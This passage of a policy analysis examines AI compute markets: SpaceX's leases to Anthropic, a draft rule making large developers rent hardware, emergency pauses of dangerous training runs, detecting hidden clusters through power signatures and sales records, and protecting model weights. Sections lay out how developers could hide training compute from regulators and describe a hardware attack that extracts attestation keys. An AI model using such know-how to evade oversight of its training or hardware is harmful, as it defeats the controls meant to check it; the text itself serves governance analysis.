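After the initial periods, SpaceX can end either lease without giving a reason. In its filing, SpaceX presents this as an advantage because it can move the capacity to its own projects if needed. SpaceX also told the Securities and Exchange Commission that either side could end the Anthropic agreements "without adverse contractual consequences", according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX used this to argue that it did not depend on the agreements and so did not have to publish them in full.

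Musk described the Anthropic deal in May as "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter", according to Gizmodo. That suggests a minimum of nine months, but the filing allowed either side to leave after about six. The filing is more reliable because SpaceX can be sued for misleading investors. Musk added that SpaceX had asked for the short term. It might want the chips back if computing power became "super tight", according to *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal* (Jain, 2026). But Musk also promised "a reasonable off-ramp", according to *How long is Anthropic’s lease with SpaceX?* (2026).

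Musk had given a different reason earlier in the month. He wrote that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies on "fair terms and pricing", but that it reserved the right to take it back if their AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) notes that this condition was not in the press release, and it is also missing from SpaceX's summary of the agreements in its filing. Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm. If the condition is in the contract, it matters most before the 90-day clause takes effect, when SpaceX has no general right to leave. After that, it would matter only if it let SpaceX act faster.

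SpaceX would lose money by taking back the chips it supplies to Google unless Grok could earn more than $11.46 an hour from each, or SpaceX benefited from weakening Google. The break-even figure for Anthropic's chips was much lower on the June terms, though Grok may also have less use for those chips because they are older.

Ninety days is very little time to replace that much hardware. By SpaceX's account, it brought the first cluster at Colossus 2 online in 91 days, which it presents as extraordinarily fast, and a new 100-megawatt data center usually takes about two years. An evicted developer would need another provider with tens of thousands of chips already free.

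### Rivals, governments and bankruptcies

Anthropic has itself restricted a customer that was moving closer to a rival. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, a maker of coding software, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Anthropic also sold its own coding tool. Its prospectus now warns investors that cloud companies might likewise disadvantage it by favoring their own models in pricing or access to computing power, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

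Separation would remove a provider's motive to hurt a competitor, but the provider could still cut off a developer because someone else offered more. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily find other customers for Anthropic's capacity during the shortage. An independent provider in that position could threaten to give notice of termination whenever it wanted a higher price. The developer has some bargaining power too. A customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. That share already fails the draft clause's 25% revenue test. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic's share would pass 40% if SpaceX's other businesses stayed the same size, even with Google paying its full fee.

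A government can also put pressure on the provider. Anthropic refused in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its tools in certain offensive operations, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. During the same period, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, then lifted the limits in late June (Newsbeast, *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico). Anthropic's prospectus lists the Pentagon among its risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

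A label like this could cut a developer off from its hardware if the government also told its contractors to stop dealing with the company. SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 larger national security missions flown in 2025, so it would find such a request hard to refuse. The sample neutrality statute would offer little protection because it lets companies turn away anyone on a federal list of national security risks. If a court counted the Pentagon's label as such a listing, every provider could drop the developer at once. A better rule would let a provider stop service only on a written government order that names the law behind it, so that the developer could challenge the order in court.

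A provider can also go bankrupt. American bankruptcy law generally lets a failed company abandon contracts it no longer wants to perform. If a landlord abandons a lease this way, the tenant can usually stay until the lease ends, but a customer that buys computing as a service can only claim damages along with the other creditors. A duty to rent would replace Anthropic's 20-year site leases with short service contracts, which would weaken Anthropic's legal position if its provider went bankrupt.

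The law could require a provider's lenders to agree in advance that if they seized the chips, they would keep serving customers who paid. Lenders on office buildings often sign similar agreements with large tenants. The provider's lenders would charge more interest, because they could no longer sell the chips to the highest bidder.

A developer's financial trouble could also disrupt supply. According to the headline of Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic has committed to billions in compute spending while its customers can leave at any time. If those customers left and Anthropic stopped paying, a provider that relied on it for 40% of its revenue might fail as well, and other developers would lose their chips through no fault of their own.

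### What it costs to protect a developer

A 24-month notice period would give a developer about as long as it takes to build a normal data center, so a new provider could take over. But it would stop the old provider from accepting better offers in the meantime. Suppose rents rose by half, from $5.27 to $7.90 per chip-hour, just as a provider gave notice on 325,000 chips. With 24 months' notice instead of three, the provider would forgo about $13 billion. If it saw a one-in-five chance of this, it would want to add about $2.6 billion to the rent in advance. Tying the rent to a market index would remove most of that cost and still protect the developer against eviction, but not against high prices.

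Using several providers protects against sudden failures, which no notice period can do. With $n$ providers of equal size, a developer that wants to lose one without losing any working capacity has to rent

$$\frac{1}{n-1}$$

more than it needs. For a developer that needs 300,000 chips at $5.27 an hour, or $13.9 billion a year, two providers would mean doubling the bill. With four, the extra cost would be about $4.6 billion.

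Most developers wouldn't need that much spare capacity. If Anthropic lost one of four providers, it could pause some research and keep Claude running. But it would still have to move the work, and software written for Google's chips doesn't run unchanged on Nvidia's. According to Newsbeast, Anthropic also warns that its other sites might not be able to make up for the loss of a large one. Having several providers also doesn't help if a government orders all of them to stop.

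The remaining safeguard is a right of appeal. Whether the provider must keep supplying during an appeal should depend on why it wants to stop. The periods below are illustrative.

| Reason for stopping | Notice | Who decides | During an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider wants the chips for another customer | 24 months | Provider | Supply continues |
| The developer hasn't paid | 60 days | Provider | Supply continues if the developer deposits the disputed sum |
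| Someone is using the machines to attack others | None | Provider, for 72 hours; then a judge | The affected machines stay offline |
| A training run looks dangerous | None | Provider or regulator, for 72 hours; then a judge | The run stays paused |
| The government orders it | Set by the order | A judge, if the developer objects | The judge may suspend the order |

### Stopping a dangerous run without controlling the developer

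A long notice period protects a developer from its provider but is useless in an emergency. The secret training run described earlier needed 32,000 chips for 90 days. Even under SpaceX's contracts, a developer that started the run on the day it received notice could finish before having to leave. A provider that is supposed to stop such a run needs the power to act within hours, and it could use the same power to threaten to cut off a customer in a dispute over rent.

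Giving the power to both the provider and a regulator doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each would spot 80% of dangerous runs and wrongly object to 5% of safe ones, and suppose they judge independently. If either can stop a run alone, together they catch 96% of the dangerous runs, but they also stop about 20 out of every 200 safe ones. If both have to agree, they wrongly stop only one safe run in 400, but they miss 36% of the dangerous ones. (The percentages are invented. In practice the regulator would often rely on the provider's records, so the two would tend to make the same mistakes.)

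A 72-hour pause, followed by a judge's decision, reduces the harm from mistakes. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can resume a paused run from the last copy and lose little besides time. The provider should have to preserve those copies. If the danger is an attack on outsiders, the provider can often disconnect the machines from the internet and leave them running. But pausing everything on Anthropic's original lease would waste about $41 million a day in rent alone, and Claude's users might lose service.

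The law could make a provider pay for a mistaken pause only when it acted in bad faith or ignored the 72-hour limit. A provider that always had to pay would hardly ever use its emergency power, but without any liability it could pause a customer whenever they had a dispute. The regulator would pay for pauses that it ordered itself.

Even then, a provider would probably pause small customers more readily than large ones. Reflection AI, which also rents from SpaceX, pays $150 million a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). This is about a twentieth of what Anthropic will pay at full delivery, so SpaceX would risk far less by stopping Reflection's work. But Anthropic can train much larger models with the hardware it rents, and an emergency power is mainly meant for those training runs. This is another reason to send usage records to the regulator and let it order a pause itself.

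## Detecting evasion and enforcing the rule

The draft clause lets a large developer control up to 10 megawatts of AI hardware and makes it rent the rest. To enforce that limit, a regulator has to find the large clusters, learn who controls each one and read the relevant contracts. If a developer controls more than the limit, the regulator must be able to make it sell the excess and fine it for delaying. The table lists who could take each step under existing law.

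| Step | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register large clusters | Nobody; the Commerce Department planned reports under the 2023 executive order, since revoked | National governments collect yearly reports from data centers of 500 kilowatts or more | A 2025 cyber security bill gives Ofcom, the communications regulator, a role in overseeing large data centers |
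| Check who owns them | The Securities and Exchange Commission, for holdings above 5% in listed companies | National ownership registers, generally for holdings above 25% | Companies House, for holdings above 25% |
| Match chip sales and grid connections | Utilities know the connections; the Commerce Department licenses some chip exports but doesn't track domestic sales | Grid operators know the connections; nobody collects chip sales | Network companies know the connections; nobody collects chip sales |
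| Audit contracts | The FTC can order companies to hand them over | The European Commission can demand documents and inspect offices | The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can demand documents |
| Order a sale | The FTC or a court, after proving an antitrust violation | The Commission, after finding a violation that milder remedies wouldn't fix | The CMA, after a market investigation, even if nobody broke the law |
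| Impose penalties | The FTC can usually seek fines only when a company breaks an existing order or a specific rule | The Commission, up to 10% of worldwide revenue | The CMA, up to 10% of worldwide revenue |

The existing powers to order a sale all come from competition law, so a regulator can use them only against harm to competition. Data centers that a developer keeps for its own use do little harm to competition. If the purpose of the rule is oversight, the legislature would have to create new powers to order a sale.

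### A register of clusters and their owners

The European Union comes closest to having a register. Data centers there must report the names of their owners and operators, but the law is about saving energy, so they don't have to report how many accelerators they hold or which developer uses them. A register for enforcing a duty to rent would need both facts, plus the length of each contract and the name of whoever can shut the machines off.

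The 2023 American executive order set its reporting threshold for clusters at a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second. A company using chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second could have put 90,000 of them in one data center, drawing well over 100 megawatts, without reporting them. A register that supports a 10-megawatt allowance has to include much smaller clusters, perhaps down to 1 megawatt, so that the regulator can add up a developer's smaller clusters.

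Landlords, cloud companies and developers should all have to file separately. If a landlord lists a ten-year lease to Anthropic and Anthropic doesn't, the regulator knows whom to question. The two could still agree to leave the lease out, but both would then be breaking the law.

Existing ownership registers are a poor guide to whether a provider meets the 5% limit on shares. A developer that owned 24% of a British provider wouldn't normally appear in the British register, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the federal government.

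Chains of companies make evasion harder to detect. Suppose a developer owns 50.1% of a fund, which owns 50.1% of another fund, and so on until the fifth company, which is a landlord. The developer controls every company in the chain, but its share of the landlord's profits is only $0.501^5$, or about 3%. An official who multiplied the percentages would find the developer's stake below the limit. Companies should therefore have to report who holds the votes at every link.

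### How much an unregistered cluster could do

A developer might also leave a cluster out of the register altogether. The computation it could then do in secret is

$$C = n \times p \times u \times t$$

where $n$ is the number of chips, $p$ is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, $u$ is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice (utilization) and $t$ is the running time in seconds. For 10,000 accelerators with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilization for 90 days,

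$$C = 10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7{,}776{,}000 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{25}\ \text{operations}$$

This is a little under a third of the chief executive's secret run in the earlier example. In a full year the cluster could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, or an eighth of the training that makes a company a large developer under the draft clause. A startup could therefore legally own such a cluster if it registered it. A large developer could not legally own it, because it uses more than 10 megawatts.

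The cluster draws about 14 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overhead. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, or 1.05 per chip, so 1.4 kilowatts allows about a third extra for everything outside the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a slightly lower estimate of about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

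Fourteen megawatts is roughly what 12,000 American homes use. The electricity company would know that it was supplying that much to one address, but many factories and hundreds of data centers use as much. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) quotes an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, counting only those labeled as data centers. According to the paper, cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data center from other buildings, and finding hidden capacity becomes intractable as the size threshold falls.

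Satellites are better at finding much larger sites. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. A 14-megawatt site can probably get its power from ordinary local lines.

A developer that generates its own power avoids the electricity company's records but may be noticed in other ways. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, flew a thermal camera over xAI's Colossus 1 and counted 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15.

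The easiest place to hide 10,000 chips is probably a known data center. They would add 1.4% to the load of a one-gigawatt campus. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking data centers for hidden rooms, but a developer wouldn't need a hidden room if its landlord registered the chips as general cloud capacity.

Sales records would help more. *An International Agreement* proposes collecting several years of them from chipmakers and distributors and comparing them with declared clusters. A regulator would start with the chips sold, subtract those that companies had registered, exported or scrapped, and look for the rest. Only a few companies make these chips, and ten thousand of them at perhaps $30,000 each would cost $300 million. Sales records would miss many of Google's TPUs, because Google designs them for its own data centers and doesn't sell them to customers.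 For those, the regulator would need delivery records from Broadcom or from the factories that make the chips.

Public information can't substitute for these records. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI, a research organization, used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for sites large and visible enough to confirm, but about 17 million chips are still outside the sites it identified, and 10,000 of them would be easy to miss.

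Employees may be the best source of evidence of evasion. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. If a similar reward were offered for reporting hidden clusters, a developer hiding one would have to trust every electrician, technician and supplier involved to stay silent when they could earn millions of dollars by reporting it.

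### Telling training from other work

An inspector who finds 14 megawatts of unregistered chips at a large developer doesn't have to prove whether they were used for training or inference, because the draft clause covers both. The distinction still matters for deciding who counts as a large developer, which depends on the number of operations used for training, and for checking what developers report about their runs.

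The number of chips and hours on a customer's bill limits how much computation the customer could have done. The 10,000 chips in the example could have performed at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, even at 100% utilization. Heim and colleagues think customers would find this kind of data difficult or impossible to alter. Customers could change their power use and network traffic to mislead the provider, but this would probably slow their work.

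Power use still reveals a good deal about the workload. Because the chips in a training run stay synchronized, their power rises and falls together. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as an industrial load that can last for months and is fairly steady when measured hour by hour. But when a large share of the chips goes idle at once, power can fall toward 20–25% of its full level within seconds and recover just as fast. Inference power varies more randomly because it depends on when users send requests.

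*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) tested how much a single chip's power draw reveals about its workload. An electrical probe recorded 930 five-second samples from an Nvidia H200 running 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy, including on models it hadn't seen. The step that adjusts the model's parameters was especially easy to recognize. An outsider can measure the current without the operator's help, and so doesn't have to rely on the chip's software readings, which the operator can fake.

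A classifier that is 97% accurate would still give a provider many false alarms. Suppose the provider has 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are unreported training runs, and the classifier gets 3% of those runs and 3% of the other jobs wrong. It would flag about 19 of the 20 runs, along with 29 innocent jobs. That is accurate enough to decide which customers to question, but cutting anyone off on that basis would be reckless. The 97% figure also applies to customers who aren't hiding anything, since it excludes 680 further samples in which Gargiulo disguised training as inference.

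A secret training run is harder to detect for a landlord that sees only the electricity meter. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a building with one meter, where smaller training jobs run alongside the main one. The jobs all repeat their steps at similar intervals, so they add similar patterns to the total power draw. This suggests that a secret run would be hardest to notice on a campus already full of training, as most of the sites that large developers lease are.

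Developers can also split a training run between providers, though this slows the run somewhat. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites an argument that this can be detected if the work on each provider's machines can be classified. The regulator would still have to combine the records from each provider, because competing providers are unlikely to show each other their customers' records.

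All of these methods work only while training and inference look different. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may become unreliable as the two converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes them. A legislature could avoid the problem by applying its threshold to all of a company's AI computation, but it would then need to exempt companies that only run other people's models.

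### What the coal railroads did

Hidden clusters are probably a smaller problem than legal evasion. A developer with good lawyers may be able to keep control of its hardware without hiding it, much as American railroads kept control of their coal.

In the early 1900s, several Pennsylvania railroads owned coal mines and also carried coal for competing mines. In 1906 Congress banned railroads from carrying goods across state lines if they had produced the goods or had "any interest, direct or indirect" in them. The ban, known as the commodities clause, took effect in 1908 and exempted timber and anything a railroad needed for its own operations.

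Many railroads held their coal through subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court at first allowed this. In *United States v. Delaware & Hudson* (1909), it decided that owning shares in a coal company, however many, did not give a railroad an interest in that company's coal. A railroad could also carry coal from its own mines if it had sold the coal in good faith before loading it.

The Court then began to look at how the companies actually worked. In 1911 it held that the Lehigh Valley Railroad would be breaking the law if, as the government alleged, it ran its coal company as a department. The Lackawanna railroad had set up a separate coal company, offered the shares to its own shareholders and sold its coal to the new company at the mine. But the contract required the new company to buy coal only from the railroad, and in 1915 the Court struck the arrangement down. In 1920 it ordered the breakup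 of the Reading Company, a holding company that owned both a railroad and a coal business.

The restrictions didn't keep getting tighter. In *United States v. Elgin, Joliet & Eastern Railway* (1936), the Court let a railroad carry steel for companies owned by its parent, U.S. Steel, because the railroad was run as a separate business. Reading, which had also put a railroad and its customer under one parent, had to split up.

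An AI developer could copy most of this. It could put its chips in a subsidiary or, like U.S. Steel, in a sister company. The draft clause covers both by treating all the companies one person controls as a single group. It would be harder to judge a landlord that has no shares in common with the developer but has agreed to buy the chips the developer picks, install them where the developer wants and rent them to nobody else for 20 years. This landlord resembles Lackawanna's coal company, which was separate on paper but couldn't choose its trading partners.

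An auditor would therefore have to read the lease and determine whether the landlord could put another customer in the building, who chose the chips, who loses money if they stand idle, and whether the landlord has ever used its right to move the tenant's work. Side agreements and loan documents matter as much as the lease. The FTC used its powers to obtain contracts like these for its study of AI partnerships, which shows that an American agency can do so.

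The coal cases were also slow. The Reading decision came twelve years after the clause took effect. If AI chips last about six years, a developer that delayed a case for that long could wear out two sets of chips before it had to sell anything. The law could prevent this by requiring developers to get approval for large leases before they switch on the machines, and to prove that the landlord is independent.

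### Ordering a sale and collecting fines

The UK has the strongest existing power to order a sale. After a market investigation, the CMA can break up a company that has done nothing illegal. In 2009 its predecessor ordered the airport owner BAA to sell three airports, including Gatwick and Stansted. BAA fought the order to sell Stansted until August 2012 and sold the airport early the next year.

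The CMA recently finished a market investigation of cloud computing but didn't use this power. In July 2025 the investigators recommended that the agency consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules on their conduct. In March 2026 the CMA instead accepted voluntary commitments from the two companies (Kirkwood, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, 2026). The law firm Steptoe approved of the compromise in *UK Competition And Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments* (2026), and reported that the CMA had lost between 20% and 30% of the staff who handle antitrust and cartel cases, which would make a complicated breakup harder to manage.

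The commitments have had some effect. Customers no longer pay to transfer their data when they change provider, according to Society for Computers & Law's *CMA consults on designating Microsoft with SMS under DMCC Act*. Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* reports that the CMA said in October that both companies could do more and that it might still open a full investigation into cloud services. The CMA's current investigation of Microsoft covers business software, and a decision is due by February 13, 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

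The European Commission is further along. It opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025 and provisionally found in June that both should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest technology platforms. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports that one reason was that AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" for companies choosing a cloud. At the end of November, the final decision was due within weeks, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, a Reuters story. The companies would then have six months to comply with limits on favoring their own products and locking customers in.

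Neither effort would make anyone sell hardware. Google's cloud isn't part of the European decision, although Google trains Gemini and rents chips to Anthropic. Microsoft has complained about the omission. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can order a company to sell part of its business, but only after repeated violations.

American agencies are mostly looking at other questions. *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook* (Kim, 2026) reports that the FTC is investigating whether Microsoft uses its software licenses and AI features to lock in customers. Even if the FTC won a licensing case, it would have no obvious ground for taking away Microsoft's data centers. Congress would have to write the duty to rent into law and give an agency the power to enforce it.

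A forced sale also needs a buyer. Few companies can afford a gigawatt of AI hardware, and at first the buyer would probably depend on the seller as its main customer. The draft clause limits that dependence to 25% of a provider's revenue, so the regulator would have to apply the grace period for new providers here too. It would also need to appoint a trustee to run the site until the sale, because it couldn't switch off a campus that serves millions of people.

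Fines have to be large enough to make evasion unprofitable. In the earlier example, a chip cost $2 an hour to own and $3 to rent, so owning saved a third of the rent. At 22V Research's estimate of $16 million in rent per megawatt a year, a hidden 14-megawatt cluster would save its owner about $75 million a year. If the owner had a 10% chance of getting caught each year, the fine would have to be over $750 million.

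European law allows that much. The maximum fine under the Digital Markets Act is 10% of worldwide revenue, according to Maruccia's *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*. But the Commission's fines have been far smaller, at €500 million for Apple, €200 million for Meta and €890 million for Google, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* (2026).

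These amounts might be just large enough to deter a developer from hiding a cluster, but they wouldn't deter one from openly keeping a one-gigawatt campus under a disputed lease. On the same assumptions, that developer would save about $5.3 billion for every year the case lasted, while all three European fines together come to about $1.8 billion. A better penalty would be a daily charge, counted from the day the violation began and set above what the developer saves each day.

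### Moving the machines abroad

A developer could also build in a country that has no such rule. The draft clause would still apply, since it covers everything a developer's group controls, wherever it is. But it would be harder to enforce. American inspectors can't enter a building in Abu Dhabi without permission, and a landlord there with no business in the United States could ignore a demand for its contracts. This is a realistic possibility, since in 2025 the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that it would build and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate.

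Heim and colleagues think oversight through compute providers can succeed only if many countries adopt it, because AI work would otherwise move to places with looser rules. They also expect this oversight to affect American providers' ability to sell abroad, including to foreign governments, which may not want their cloud company reporting to the US government.

The United States has the most leverage, since Nvidia and most of the leading developers are American. It could refuse to license exports of advanced chips unless the buyer was independent of every large developer and agreed to inspections. This condition could make a rule effective in Abu Dhabi, but it wouldn't affect Chinese developers that use Chinese chips. American developers would bear the cost of renting while some of their competitors didn't.

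The EU and the UK would find it hard to act alone. They could fine an American developer or stop it from selling its models to Europeans, but they couldn't easily force the sale of a data center campus in Ohio if the American government objected. President Trump's anger at the Digital Markets Act has already complicated trade talks, according to Bloomberg, even though that law mostly regulates how companies behave rather than what they own. If they barred a model instead, their own businesses would lose access to it.

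The wording of the rule also affects what a developer would have to move to avoid it. If the rule covered only hardware within a country, a developer could keep its headquarters there and build its next data center campus abroad. If it covered domestic companies wherever their hardware was, the developer would have to move its headquarters and perhaps much of its staff, and it might lose government contracts. Few developers would do that to save a third of their rent, but a new company could start in another country.

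## What separation would cost, and what earlier separations show

Google trains Gemini on accelerators it designs, in data centers it owns. Under the draft clause it would have to rent those machines from another company, which would want a profit. Google would also have to discuss its engineering plans with outsiders, persuade one of them to build what it needs, and keep its most valuable files on machines it doesn't control. Governments have separated telephone, electricity and railway companies, so there is some evidence of how large such disadvantages are and whether the benefits outweigh them.

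### Two profit margins instead of one

Suppose customers buy $Q$ units of an AI service when the price is $P = 10 - Q$ dollars, and each unit costs $2 to supply, all of it for hardware. A company with no competitors that owns both the hardware and the model earns

$$(P - 2)\,Q = (8 - Q)\,Q$$

which is largest when $Q = 4$. It charges $6 and makes $16.

Now split the company in two. The hardware owner charges the developer $w$ per unit, and the developer's best choice is to sell $(10 - w)/2$ units. The owner knows this, so it picks the $w$ that maximizes

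$$(w - 2)\,\frac{10 - w}{2}$$

and arrives at $6. The developer then charges $8 and sells 2 units. The owner makes $8 and the developer $4, which is $4 less in total than the single company made, and customers pay a third more for half as much. Economists call this double marginalization. Each company adds its own margin and ignores the sales that its margin costs the other.

| Arrangement | Rent per unit | Price to users | Units sold | Combined profit |
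|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company owns both | none | $6 | 4 | $16 |
| One provider, one developer | $6 | $8 | 2 | $12 |
| Four providers, one developer | $3.60 | $6.80 | 3.2 | $15.36 |
| Many competing providers, one developer | $2 | $6 | 4 | $16 |
| One provider, many competing developers | $6 | $6 | 4 | $16 |
| One provider that also charges a fixed fee | $2 plus the fee | $6 | 4 | $16 |

Competition at either stage removes one of the margins. Four providers are enough to remove most of that margin, if each decides how much capacity to rent out and takes the others' capacity as given. With strong competition at both stages, the price would fall toward $2, well below what the single company charged.

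A fixed fee works even when there is only one provider. The provider rents out its hardware at cost, so the developer sells 4 units and makes $16 before paying the fee. Any fee between $8 and $12 leaves both companies better off than the $6 rent does. Gugler, Rammerstorfer and Schmitt (2011), in *The Trade-off Between Static and Dynamic Efficiency in Electricity Markets*, report a similar objection from the economist Michael Pollitt, who pointed out that double-margin models assume a single price per unit, while electricity companies usually charge in other ways.

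Large compute contracts already work partly like this. Google pays SpaceX a fixed monthly fee, so it pays no extra rent to answer one more question. But the fee depends on how many GPUs Google takes, so a high fee still discourages it from taking more.

Fixed fees are harder on small developers. A developer with half as many customers at every price would make $8 before the fee, so it couldn't pay a $10 fee. A provider could offer a second plan with no fee and a higher hourly rent. A neutrality rule would have to allow both plans as long as any developer could choose either.

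Developers that rent hardware already pay their provider's profit margin. The extra cost of separation would fall on Google, Meta and xAI, which use hardware that they or their parent companies own.

### Designing chips and models together

Google began using its TPUs in 2015. It had calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need twice as many data centers. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers, so Google's engineers built a chip that did little else. In 2017 they reported that it ran Google's own networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the ordinary processors and GPUs of its time. Nvidia's GPUs have since become much more specialized for AI, so a gap that large is unlikely today.

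The advantage of one owner now probably lies more in planning. A new chip takes years to design, so engineers have to decide how much memory it needs, how fast it must exchange data with other chips and how to cool it before the models it will run exist. A company that makes both chips and models can ask its own researchers what those models are likely to need, and it can design the building and the network for them too. At 22V Research's estimate of $16 million per megawatt a year, every percentage point of efficiency lost on a one-gigawatt campus costs $160 million a year.

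Outside customers do well with Google's TPUs. Apple trained a language model on 8,192 of them in 2024, and Anthropic uses them alongside Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. A developer can therefore train on a chip without owning it or belonging to the company that designed it, though TPUs might not have been as good if Google's model researchers had never advised the chip designers.

Anthropic's work with Amazon is better evidence on that point. Anthropic's engineers write low-level software for Amazon's Trainium chip and advise Amazon on later versions, so two companies can design hardware together, which Barnett would call an ordinary division of labor. But Amazon owns part of Anthropic, which makes both more willing to share their plans. The draft clause's limits on shares, staff and information would rule out much of this cooperation.

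A drafter could keep most of the benefit by exempting joint chip design from the information limits, provided the engineers involved have no part in renting out hardware or setting prices. Google could still design TPUs and sell them to a provider, but the provider might prefer Nvidia's chips, which are easier to rent to another customer if Google leaves.

In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) argue that integration between clouds and AI developers can create efficiencies and lower prices, and that regulators should judge each practice on its own facts. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, though Meyers and Bourreau take sole responsibility for its views. Case-by-case review suits a regulator deciding whether a discount is fair, but it is less useful for deciding who may own a data center, because a company needs to know the answer before it builds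 one.

### Building for a customer that may walk away

Suppose a provider considers building a $10 billion site with cooling and wiring for one developer's unusual chips. The site is worth $13 billion to that developer and $6 billion to anyone else, and the companies agree on a price of $11 billion. Once the site exists, the developer can demand a lower price, and the provider would be better off accepting $7 billion than looking for another tenant. A provider that expects this won't build, although both companies would have gained at the agreed price.

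Economists call this problem hold-up. It can also hurt the developer, because a provider can raise the rent by nearly as much as moving would cost. A company that owns both the site and the model avoids the problem because it has no one to renegotiate with.

Long contracts are the usual solution. If the developer commits to paying the full $11 billion before construction starts, the provider can sue for the money, and a bank will lend against the contract. OpenAI's 20-year lease in Ohio is one such contract. But no contract covers everything that might happen in 20 years. If the next chips need a different cooling system, for example, the two companies will have to argue about who pays for it.

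The draft clause's three-year limit on exclusive use makes this problem worse. Suppose a provider spends $30 billion on hardware that lasts six years, and rents it to a developer for $6 billion a year after running costs. By the end of a three-year lease it has recovered $18 billion. If newer chips have by then halved the rent, the next three years bring in $9 billion, and the provider is $3 billion short. It would therefore want $7 billion a year from the first developer, or about 17% more. (This ignores interest.)

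A developer could still promise to buy a fixed amount of computing for ten years and let the provider decide which machines supply it. The provider's lenders would get a predictable income, and the developer wouldn't control any particular building. This works better for ordinary chips than for the site with the unusual cooling, because the provider must be able to move the work elsewhere.

SpaceX could accept 90-day notice periods in its leases because Musk's companies had built Colossus 1 for their own use and other customers were waiting for the chips. A provider that has to borrow $30 billion for a new site, with no model of its own to run there, would probably insist on longer contracts.

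### Model weights on another company's machines

The parameters of a trained model, or weights, can fit on a cheap portable drive. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes. Anyone who copies them can use the model without paying to train it, and can train away its safeguards. On rented hardware, a dishonest technician at the provider might copy them, and so might hackers who break into the provider's systems.

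Ordinary encryption protects the weights on a disk or in transit. But a chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them, and an administrator who controls the machine can normally read its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the developer's program in a sealed area that the administrator's software can't read. The chip signs a statement of what software it is running, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The developer checks the signature and the software before sending the key that unlocks the weights.

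This is much easier on one chip than on a large cluster. A large model is spread over many chips that constantly exchange data, so the protection has to cover every connection between them, and encrypting that traffic can slow the work. Nvidia's H100, its first GPU with confidential computing, didn't encrypt the fast links between GPUs. Later Nvidia designs do, and in January 2026 the company announced a system that protects a whole rack of 72 GPUs. The 32,000 chips in the secret training run described earlier would fill about 440 such racks. The developer would also have to protect the network between the racks, the storage, and the copies of the model that it saves during training.

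The protection is also weaker against someone who can touch the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company described a device costing less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract the keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign their statements. With those keys, an attacker could present an unprotected machine as a protected one, even one with Nvidia GPUs. A provider's repair staff have the physical access this attack requires.

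Confidential computing doesn't stop a provider from counting chips, measuring power or switching machines off, so most of the oversight that Heim and colleagues describe would still be possible.

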